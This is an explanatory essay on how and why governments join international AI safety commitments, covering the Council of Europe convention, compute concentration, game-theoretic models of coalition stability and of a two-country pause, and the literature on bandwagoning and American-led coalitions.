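# How states join coordinated international commitments on AI safety

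## What joining an AI safety commitment involves

An international AI safety commitment is a joint promise by several governments to limit the harm artificial intelligence could do. It can range from continuing to talk to refusing to sell certain chips to certain buyers. Governments had already agreed on general principles for AI, for instance in 2019 at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, but commitments about the most powerful systems date largely from November 2023, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

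Most of these commitments begin with a *lead actor*, the state or small group of states that acts first and asks others to follow, as Britain did at Bletchley. If several states then act together, with or without a treaty, they have taken a *joint measure*. For example, two countries might both stop selling the same machine to the same customer.

A government that joins decides whether to sign, when to sign, and what to contribute. The record so far of the Council of Europe's convention on AI shows that these decisions can be largely separate. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day, Japan and Canada five months later, and Albania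 in June 2026. By late October 2026 none of the five had ratified the convention, which would make it binding on them. The number of signatures is therefore decent evidence of whether states join but poor evidence of what they are willing to give up, and a theory that explains the first well may explain the second badly.

### Forms of commitment

Commitments on AI take five main forms, which run roughly from cheap to costly.

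The least demanding commitment is a declaration, a text in which governments state a common view. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories praised AI's "enormous global opportunities" and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". To join, a government has to send a representative and accept the wording, but it need not change any law.

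An open call requires about as little of governments, but they can add their names after the launch. One example is the 2023 Call to Action from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Timing matters more with this form because a government can wait to see who else signs.

Joining a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, takes people and money. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, which set up an international network of these institutes. The Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank, said members might share expertise, datasets, infrastructure and common ways of measuring risk. A state without an institute has little to share. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had each founded one since the Bletchley summit, and the EU had set up an AI office with a safety unit.

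Matching another state's export controls costs a country's firms sales. An export control requires companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad, and a second state matches it by passing a similar rule, so that its own firms do not take over the lost business. After the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make such machines, introduced licence requirements in 2023. A lead actor can also go ahead without anyone matching it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any data centre abroad that rents Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of computing power. It covers data centres in Southeast Asia because they use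 American chips, so no government there had to agree to it.

A treaty that states must ratify, such as the Council of Europe's convention, involves the most procedure: negotiation, signature, a parliamentary vote in many countries, and then regular reports. It is not necessarily the most expensive form of commitment. A licensing rule can cost a machine maker sales from the day it takes effect, while a treaty with wide exemptions may cost a government little beyond paperwork.

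### Signing, ratifying and binding texts

A text is binding when the states that conclude it intend to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists three further conditions for a treaty: it must be in writing, international law must govern it, and the parties must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. A text's title does not determine whether it is binding. Diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are creating no obligations, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Lawyers call non-binding commitments soft law, and Natorski uses that term for what states have negotiated on AI. A government that ignores such a text may damage its reputation, but the other signatories have no legal claim against it.

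Joining a binding agreement often takes more than a signature. States can consent to a treaty by signing it, but in modern practice they often do so by a separate, later act of ratification (Bradley, 2011, *Treaty Signature*). For a treaty with many parties, this usually means depositing a formal document with a central keeper. A signature that still awaits ratification, called a "simple signature", authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, it also creates a duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The signatory does not yet have to carry out the treaty.

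The convention on AI has had signatories for two years but is not yet in force. Under Article 30 (Council of Europe, 2024), it enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, and only the EU had ratified, in May. The EU is not a Council member state, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from member states. No EU country has signed under its own name. Unless one does, those three must come from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

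The delay also prevents some states from joining for now. A state outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting can accede, meaning join a treaty that others negotiated, only once the convention is in force and only if the parties unanimously agree to invite it.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, offers two reasons why states sign the convention but then don't ratify it. The first is that ratifying is more work than signing, since it involves ministries, lawyers and often parliament. The second is political. Once the convention is in force, a standing meeting of its members, called the Conference of the Parties, would interpret the text, follow how governments apply it and in time build up shared expectations, though it would have no power to punish. Meanwhile, the signatories already have the reputation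 of supporting the first binding AI treaty. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outside reading of governments' motives, and two years is not a long time for a treaty to wait.

Even a binding commitment can change very little. A commitment's *depth* is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway, so a promise to keep an existing law is shallow. The convention is fairly shallow by this measure. Its articles mostly oblige parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that already has suitable laws can just maintain them. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, which is the subject of much of the worry about powerful AI. Parties also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would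 apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine reserved the right to take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect.

The EU, the only party to ratify the convention so far, declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act, which it had passed in June 2024. For other reasons, it had already done most of the work needed to comply. This is a single case, but it is a reason to ask how much each signatory had to change.

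### Who holds the compute

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It matters for agreements because it is physical and comparatively easy to count. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that most would regulate any model whose training used more than a set number of calculations. The proposed thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. According to the review, many existing initiatives rely instead on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

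Compute is also extremely concentrated, which makes AI an unusual subject for international agreement. Nearly every country emits carbon dioxide, so a climate promise constrains nearly every country that makes one, but few countries could build a frontier AI system (one at the leading edge of capability).

The research group Epoch AI estimates national shares of AI compute from customs records, which is feasible because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is growing, and reached 78% for the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report from Taipei on the same research. China has about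 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones, partly because of export controls.

These are estimates, and the Chinese figure is the less certain one. An earlier count by Epoch AI, which added up known clusters of chips, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025. Both methods put the United States far ahead of China.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. When the US government makes a commitment on AI, these companies have to carry out much of it.

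Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Fabricating these chips is a *chokepoint*, a step in the supply chain that only one or a few countries can perform. Most other states buy from these few countries. An Oxford University analysis, summarised in the Croatian magazine Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found data centres capable of training or running AI in only 33 countries, and hardware relevant to training advanced models in 24. Even the wealthier *middle powers*, the states other than the United States and China with enough money, technology or diplomatic weight to matter in AI, have little AI computing capacity. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom used to be leaders in supercomputing but now play "marginal roles" in AI supercomputers, according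 to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

The same study cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent computing power from across the world. The clearest example is China, whose companies get about a fifth of their compute remotely from data centres abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate. Ownership and location also differ in the supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided that chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries hold a position in each. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place there. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own firms hold one position. Liu and Turobov add that neither where a company is based nor where an activity takes place is enough to establish that the country's government controls the activity.

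Most governments give up almost nothing by promising that frontier models will be trained carefully, because nobody on their territory trains any. A commitment begins to constrain them when it covers the chips they buy, the machines they sell or the data centres they host. A long list of signatories to a text about frontier models therefore matters little unless it includes the United States or China.

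### Why a state might join

Four more terms come from the general study of international agreements. The *participation condition* requires that a state be at least as well off inside an agreement as outside it. A country that would lose more in machine sales than it gains in safety fails the condition and should stay out unless someone compensates it. *Free riding* means benefiting from an agreement while staying out of it or not paying for it. A government free rides if it funds no testing and relies on warnings from the British institute. A *club* is a group that gives its members benefits that outsiders are denied. States that sell each other advanced chips freely and demand a licence from everyone else have formed a club. *Bandwagoning* means siding with a strong state, for safety or for gain, instead of opposing it. A government that drops its Chinese suppliers to secure American chips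 is bandwagoning for gain.

Researchers and officials give four explanations for why states join. A government may decide that the benefits of membership, such as access to a club's chips, outweigh the burdens of the commitment. It may depend on a powerful state such as the US or China for defence, trade or technology, and so stand to lose by refusing and gain by agreeing. It may fear a harm that no state can keep out alone. Or other states may already have joined, with each new signature making it more awkward, or less useful, to stay outside.

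## The view that states join when membership pays

The cost-benefit view treats the participation condition as the main reason governments join agreements or stay out of them. The economist Scott Barrett has given this view its most exact form, mainly in work on environmental treaties. No world government can force a state into a treaty or keep it there, so Barrett looked for treaties that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that every member prefers to stay in and every outsider prefers to stay out. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he built two models of such treaties. He concluded from both that when many states share a problem, these treaties can achieve little more than states would achieve without them.

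All states may gain a great deal if all of them cooperate. But a government deciding whether to join compares membership with free riding while the others keep cooperating, not with a world without the treaty.

### Why large coalitions fall apart

Take N identical states that can each restrain some harmful activity. For the climate this would be emissions, and for AI it might be training runs that nobody knows how to make safe. Each unit of restraint, whoever supplies it, is worth b to every state. A state that restrains by q pays a cost of cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. Its payoff is

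b × (total restraint by all N states) − cq²/2

A state acting alone restrains until the loss from another unit would exceed the benefit b it gets back, which happens at q = b/c. Members of a coalition of k states decide together. A unit of restraint is worth bk to the group, so each member restrains by bk/c. Outsiders stay at b/c.

With ten states and b = c = 1, total restraint is 10 if there is no agreement and 100 if all ten join. If only three join, it is 16, since the three members restrain by 3 each and the seven outsiders by 1 each. Full membership would raise every state's payoff from 9.5 with no agreement to 50.

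Full membership would not last, though. If one of the ten left, the other nine would each restrain by 9 instead of 10 and the leaver would restrain by 1, so the total would fall from 100 to 82. The leaver would lose 18 in benefits, but its costs would drop from 50 to 0.5, leaving it with 81.5 instead of 50. Every other member has the same incentive to leave.

The general result takes only a little algebra. Measured in units of b²/c, a member of a coalition of k gets k²/2 + N − k. If it leaves and the others adjust, it gets (k − 1)² + N − k + 1/2. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from leaving:

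(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

A member of a two-state group does better by staying, a member of a three-state group is indifferent between staying and leaving, and a member of any larger group does better by leaving.

| Members | Total restraint | Payoff of each member | Payoff after leaving | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
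| 6 | 40 | 22 | 29.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation* that the limit of three members does not depend on b or c. A larger benefit makes the other members' restraint more valuable, but it also makes membership more demanding, and the two effects cancel. So if every government came to believe that AI was ten times as dangerous, they would all have more to gain from a large treaty, but a treaty with more than three members would still be unstable.

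The limit on membership depends on the model's assumptions. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) used a model in which each state either cooperates or doesn't, and found that for some problems three states are too many while for others 200 are few enough. Cooperation holds only if the members' threat to abandon it when one state defects is believable. When cooperation is very valuable, the threat isn't believable, because the remaining states would rather carry on without the defector. Suppose cooperating costs a state 100. In the simplest version of the model, three states can sustain cooperation only if each gains no more than 50 from it. The most each can gain falls to about 11 for ten states and about 0.5 for 200. Barrett concluded that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, "that is, when a global agreement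 isn't really needed".

Barrett had the ozone layer and the climate in mind, and AI differs from them in two ways. Because compute is so concentrated, a coalition of two or three states could provide most of the restraint that matters. A limit of three members is a much bigger problem for the climate. But an outsider in these models gains only by avoiding the burden of restraint. A state that keeps training AI systems while its rivals pause also gets ahead of them, so staying out is more tempting than the models imply.

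### Penalties and payments

A penalty on outsiders changes the result. If members can impose a loss of (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 on any state that leaves, all k members stay. Four members need a penalty of 1.5, and ten need 31.5, which is more than half of what each gets from the treaty.

The best-known treaty with a penalty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its trade rules, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. Members also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals and ban their import from non-members, and to look into banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them. A state that never joined could still trade if it supplied data showing that it was keeping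 to the limits and a meeting of the members found that it was, so the penalty was for free riding rather than for not joining.

According to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), members never had to impose these restrictions because the threat was enough. Other states believed the threat because the restrictions would have helped the members that applied them, by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members never introduced the ban on products made with the chemicals because experts judged it impracticable.

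Besides the trade incentives, rich countries paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Ozone was also an unusually easy problem because the damage was large, the substitutes were cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that a package like this can bring in nearly every state, but much weaker evidence of what the trade rules would have done by themselves.

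A trade ban also differs from a fixed fine because the loss it imposes on outsiders grows as more states join. In the ten-state example, if trade between any two states is worth 4 to each and members refuse to trade with outsiders, the first state to join loses its trade with the other nine, while the last state outside has nobody to trade with. When the gains from free riding are included, each of the first six states would lose by joining, the seventh would break even, and the last three would gain. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does.

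Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, also found that linking trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game, in which a state's best choice depends on whether enough others take part. The Montreal Protocol seems to have gained enough members to make joining the best choice for the rest. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market open to non-signatories shrank with each new member until states had little choice but to join.

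In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed applying this to the climate through what he called climate clubs. According to the article *Earth stewardship*, participating countries would give each other trade benefits that others could not get, and a country could join by adopting climate-friendly policies.

Barrett is doubtful about broad trade penalties for the climate. A penalty has to be severe to change a government's behaviour, but more severe threats are usually less believable. The target may also regard the penalty as illegitimate and start a trade war. Barrett's example of a threat that worked comes from trade law. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. With a US presidential election approaching, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted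 the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The EU's threat was believable because carrying it out would have hurt only the United States.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the main penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was a tighter limit in the following period. A country could avoid this penalty by insisting on a generous new limit or by not ratifying the next agreement.

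### Depth against membership

Real treaties often have far more than three members. The average environmental agreement has 25, according to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. If the theory is right about free riding, one possible explanation is that most agreements require very little.

Barrett's 1998 paper recounts a debate over why states comply with treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had argued in 1995 that states generally keep their promises because of a norm of compliance, and that treaties rarely provide for sanctions and states rarely use them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states complied so well because they avoided deep cooperation, being unwilling or unable to provide the enforcement it would need. Barrett partly agreed with both sides. He argued that even if a norm makes every member comply, no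 norm obliges a state to become a member, so deep cooperation can still fail.

In the ten-state model, each state restrains by 1 without an agreement, and under the best treaty for all ten, each would add 9. A shallow treaty might require only two-ninths of the extra restraint that would be best for its members, however many there are. With ten members, each adds 2. If one leaves, it saves the cost of its extra restraint, but the other nine reduce theirs slightly, and the leaver's payoff stays at 25.5. The treaty can therefore keep all ten members without penalizing those who leave. Total restraint is then 30, which is nearly twice what three fully committed members would achieve and less than a third of the 100 that full cooperation would give. Harstad cites a 2008 paper by Michael Finus and Stefan Maus for the general point that "modesty may pay".

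A shallow agreement may therefore do more good than a deep one with few members, but it may also achieve very little. Barrett observes that almost every country joined the UN's 1992 climate convention and that compliance was perfect, but that it did not require anyone to cut emissions. Governments that weigh the advantages and disadvantages of joining would be expected to support texts that demand little of them, but so would governments that copy each other or want to please a powerful friend. Broad support for such texts therefore does little to test the view that states join when membership benefits them.

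Harstad instead explains large coalitions by how long treaties last. If an expected member stays away, the others may sign only a short agreement and hope that it will join the next one. Short agreements discourage investment in green technology, because a country that has already invested can expect a tighter limit in the next negotiation. This hurts every country, including the one that stayed away, so staying away becomes less attractive. It is hard to know whether anything similar would happen with AI. There would have to be some investment that makes restraint easier and that other governments could take advantage of in the next round of talks.

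### An AI pause between two rivals

Barrett found that once a treaty can deter states from leaving, it can also deter them from breaking the rules, since the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left. But this finding assumes that the other members notice violations. Harstad points out that a state that cheats in secret can expect the others to keep their promises until they find out, so compliance can be harder to achieve than participation.

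*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies cost-benefit reasoning to a pause in frontier AI and treats secret cheating as the main problem. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted a test for proposals such as Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under that plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development under inspection in 2035 and restart in 2040.

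Gan's example has two countries, one six months behind the other, and a proposed pause of 36 months. With only two countries, refusing to join is not a way to free ride, because there is no agreement left to benefit from and both countries race. What each country has to fear is that the other will sign and then carry on in secret. The game has four possible payoffs, the same for both countries:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
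|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs come from assumed numbers. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the future is worth 4, split equally unless only one country advances. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance, although both would prefer a joint pause.

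Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings per month it would produce if a country were cheating. Monitoring must be neither too weak nor too expensive.

The deterrence floor is the least monitoring that makes cheating not worthwhile. A country gets 2.5 if it complies and 3.2 if it cheats successfully, but only the race payoff of 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Discovery is in time if it happens before the follower catches up with the paused leader, which would take 12 months at the start of the pause. Over 12 months, about 0.032 findings per month are enough to reach that chance.

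The participation ceiling is the most monitoring that either country will pay for. Each is better off by 1.5 under the pause than in a race. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit, so a country will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Above that, it would do better to refuse the agreement and race.

The agreement is possible as long as the floor is below the ceiling, but the floor rises over time because compute keeps growing during the pause, even though nobody uses it to train stronger models. A country that starts cheating in the second year has more chips than it had in the first and needs less time to catch up, so its rival needs more monitoring to detect the cheating.

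| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring floor (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches the maximum that the pause justifies. At any later review, the two countries could still monitor each other closely enough to deter cheating, but the burden would outweigh the benefit of the pause, so joining would no longer be worthwhile.

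Gan states that the inputs are assumptions, and that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Month 18.9 is not a forecast, and it changes a lot with the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. With a two-month delay in restarting, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring.

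The direction of the effect is more reliable than the date. In every variant that starts with some time to respond, that time shrinks as compute grows. But Gan treats the growth of compute as given, and a treaty that also limited new data centres might slow it. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which may matter a great deal to governments. Even where an agreement would be worthwhile, the countries might still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

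### Proposals that try to make AI agreements pay

Some proposals for AI agreements try to change what states gain by joining and lose by staying out. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify states, rather than companies, whose oversight of AI meets a common standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Access to members' markets would then depend on certification, much as access to the refrigerant trade depended on joining the Montreal Protocol.

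The import ban would face the problem that defeated the ozone negotiators. Most goods carry no trace of the AI that helped design or produce them, so customs officers would have to know how each was made. A ban on chip sales is easier to enforce. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A club needs its benefit to be excludable, because states have no reason to join for something that members cannot withhold from outsiders. Such a ban matters only to states that want advanced chips and cannot make enough of their own. That describes nearly all middle powers, but it is less true of China, which makes some of its own chips and has already had to do without many American ones.

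Other proposals rely on benefit sharing, in which members receive part of what the agreement produces, such as access to AI systems or computing power. Scholefield and colleagues describe several plans under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a certain size, which would give it benefits to share.

In the ten-state model, a benefit for members has the same effect as a penalty for outsiders. A benefit of 1.5 per member holds four states together, and 31.5 holds all ten. But a threat that works costs nothing because it never has to be carried out, while benefits have to be provided for as long as the agreement lasts. Identical states cannot bribe each other to stay, since each would be paying for its own bribe. The money has to come from something that membership creates, like the laboratory's products, or from rich members who pay poorer ones, as in the Montreal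 fund.

Heavy penalties can also put off honest states if inspectors sometimes accuse countries that are keeping the rules. A larger penalty then discourages both cheating and joining. Better inspection discourages cheating without discouraging joining, although somebody has to pay for it, as in Gan's model. Restraint is also combined with pressure on outsiders in a proposed middle-power coalition and in the draft agreements of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

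### States that differ and don't know their payoffs

The models in this section mostly assume that states are identical and know what each outcome is worth to them. Neither assumption is true, and Barrett calls the first plainly unrealistic.

Differences between states make agreement harder, but they can be included in the theory. Suppose that one of the ten states values restraint half as much as the others do. Under a treaty in which everyone restrains by 10, it gets 50 − 50 = 0, compared with about 4.6 without a treaty. It would fail the participation condition even if leaving destroyed the treaty. The other nine gain about 40 each, so they could easily compensate it or ask less of it.

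In the Kyoto Protocol, governments gave Russia and other former communist countries more emission permits than they needed and set no limits for developing countries. This brought in more members but weakened the commitments. The country with less to gain also limits the agreement in Gan's two-country model. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date for an agreement moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it is month 2.9.

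Ignorance is the more serious objection, particularly for AI. Gan replaced the assumed catastrophe probabilities with those of the scenario behind the model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less likely to end in catastrophe, and an agreement becomes possible between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder version, in which a race ends in catastrophe 28% of the time, cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement expires at month 0.1. Informed people hold beliefs across this range, so two governments could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a pause agreement is worth signing.

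Some experimental evidence suggests that such uncertainty matters. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports on groups that had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe without knowing exactly how much was enough. The groups did not contribute more as a precaution. Those results and earlier ones suggest that people may need to know the threshold to within 10 to 30% before they act together. The study concerns the climate and its subjects were not governments, but estimates of AI risk are nowhere near as precise as 10 to 30%.

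Defenders of the cost-benefit view can reply that governments don't need exact numbers. A trade ministry can tell roughly whether losing access to advanced chips would be worse than adopting a licensing rule. This is fair, but it limits what the view can explain. If an analyst infers a government's payoffs from its decision to join, the theory will fit every case without explaining why any government joined. The view explains more when someone can estimate the payoffs before the government decides, as with a machine maker's lost sales or a promised shipment of chips.

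The ten-state model also assumes that states are identical, so every member contributes equally to the trade ban. It therefore cannot show which states could make a penalty large enough. A few countries control the supply of advanced AI chips, and an outsider could lose more if the United States alone refused to supply it than if many smaller members acted together.

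## The view that states follow a powerful leader

On the view that states follow a powerful leader, a government's decision to join an agreement depends mostly on which state is asking. Often one state wants the agreement more than the others do, and it can reward the governments that join and punish those that refuse.

This view overlaps with the cost-benefit view, since a favour from Washington is also a benefit of joining. But in Barrett's models, members gain from what the agreement achieves or from trade with other members, whereas a follower may gain only from the leader. That reward may have nothing to do with the agreement's subject.

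Almost all the research concerns alliances and wars, in which governments risk soldiers' lives. An AI commitment usually requires much less, so this research is probably more useful for predicting which states a leader can win over than what those states will want in return.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

Political scientists disagree about whether states tend to side with a strong state or against it. Stephen Walt holds that they usually *balance*, or ally with others against whichever state threatens them most. The threat a state poses depends on its total power, its distance, its capacity to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. In *The origins of alliances*, Walt drew on a detailed study of the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states were more likely to join together against a threatening power than to ally with it. Foreign aid and ideology mattered less. One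 reason to balance, he argued in a 1985 article quoted in the reading notes *Walt* (2008), is that allying with the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies.

Walt defines bandwagoning as siding with the source of danger, and he thinks mostly weak states do it. He also expects somewhat more of it when a state has no credible allies or when the outcome of a war is nearly certain.

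Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that this definition predetermines the result. Walt looked only at states facing a serious external threat, and counted them as bandwagoning only if they gave in to it. This leaves out states that face no threat and join the stronger side for a share of the gains. Schweller returned to an older usage, in which bandwagoning means joining the stronger coalition for any reason, and argued that the usual reason is gain. Such states resemble delegates at an American party convention who back the likely nominee because they hope for jobs later.

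Schweller's examples come from five centuries of European diplomacy. In 1670 Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory for joining an attack on the Dutch. Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states willingly joined Napoleon, who enlarged them at the expense of smaller ones. In 1807, soon after beating the Russian army, he offered the tsar control of Finland and European Turkey, and Russia became his ally. Napoleon then lost most of his allies by attacking them. Schweller concludes that rewards attract followers better than force does, because a state that joins under duress will leave at the first chance.

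These cases show that bandwagoning for profit happens, but not how often, because Schweller picked them to illustrate the argument and did not count the cases that went the other way. Most also involve dividing up conquered land. A share of a leader's chips or investment is a milder reward, although the reasoning is much the same.

Schweller also predicts whom a state will follow by comparing what it would sacrifice to gain something new with what it would sacrifice to keep what it has. A state that would sacrifice more to keep what it has is satisfied and will support the existing order, even when that side is already stronger. If gains matter more to it, the state is dissatisfied and will lean towards a rising challenger. On this account, a government content with today's distribution of AI capability would have more reason to accept limits, whoever proposes them, than one that hopes to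 catch up.

The same decision can be bandwagoning under one definition and balancing under the other. When Japan matched American controls on chipmaking equipment for China, it sided with the state that has the most compute, which is bandwagoning in the older sense. If it did so because it sees China as the more dangerous neighbour, Walt would call it balancing. The number of states on the American side therefore cannot settle the dispute. Better evidence would be whether states with little to fear from China also join, and whether they join only when Washington offers them something.

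### Who joins American-led coalitions

Military coalitions allow a better test than single alliances because the United States has led many of them and the record of who sent troops is fairly complete. A 2007 study by the political scientist Atsushi Tago examined why states join these coalitions. *Buying Friends?* (Riegler, Lis and Hisarciklilar, 2017) summarises the influences in that study under four headings: a state's power and position, its similarity to the United States, its conditions at home, and the purpose and legitimacy of the operation. *Too many problems at home to help you* (Tago, 2014) later found that riots and violent protests significantly reduce the chance that a state takes part.

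In 2009, the political scientist David Lake used Tago's work to test whether dependence on the United States explains why states join the coalitions it leads. The data covered 15 such coalitions between 1950 and 2000. Lake measured security dependence by the presence of American forces and the lack of alliances independent of Washington, and economic dependence by currency and trade links. States that scored higher on either index were more likely to send troops.

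Henke (2017), in *The Politics of Diplomacy*, reran Lake's analysis with one more variable, the number of treaties and shared memberships of international organisations that connect a state to the United States. States with more of these ties participated more, and with the ties included in the model, the security index no longer had a significant effect. The economic index kept its effect, which came from the currency link rather than from trade.

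Henke then assembled a larger set of 41 coalitions from 1990 to 2005. The estimates below hold everything else at its average.

| Ties with the United States | Chance of joining | Chance of sending at least 100 troops |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (the average) | 15% | 3% |
| 129 | 25% | 6% |
| 188 | 37% | 11% |

Formal alliances did not make states more likely to join, and Henke notes that Scott Wolford's 2015 work on coalitions has a similar result. Henke's explanation is that an alliance shows American officials what a government thinks about security, while dealings over trade, aid, energy and finance also show them what else it wants, so that they can put together an offer it will accept.

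This is plausible, but counting treaties doesn't show how diplomats used them. States with many ties to Washington may simply be friendlier to it. Henke controls for wealth, democracy and similar voting at the United Nations, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The definition of "American-led" is also broad. Of the 41 operations, 36 ran under an international organisation such as the UN or NATO, and the United States counts as the leader if it organised the operation politically. An agreement among a few states to stop selling a machine has little in common with a UN peacekeeping force.

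The studies conflict on trade. Riegler and colleagues studied 115 countries, 30 of which sent troops to Iraq between 2003 and 2009, and found that trade with the United States was associated with joining, but American investment and military aid were not. In the 41 coalitions Henke studied, dependence on American trade made a state less likely to join. The clearer of the two Iraq results is for growth in trade after 2001, which could have been a reward for sending troops rather than a reason to send them. Trade figures alone are therefore a poor basis for predicting which states will follow an American AI measure.

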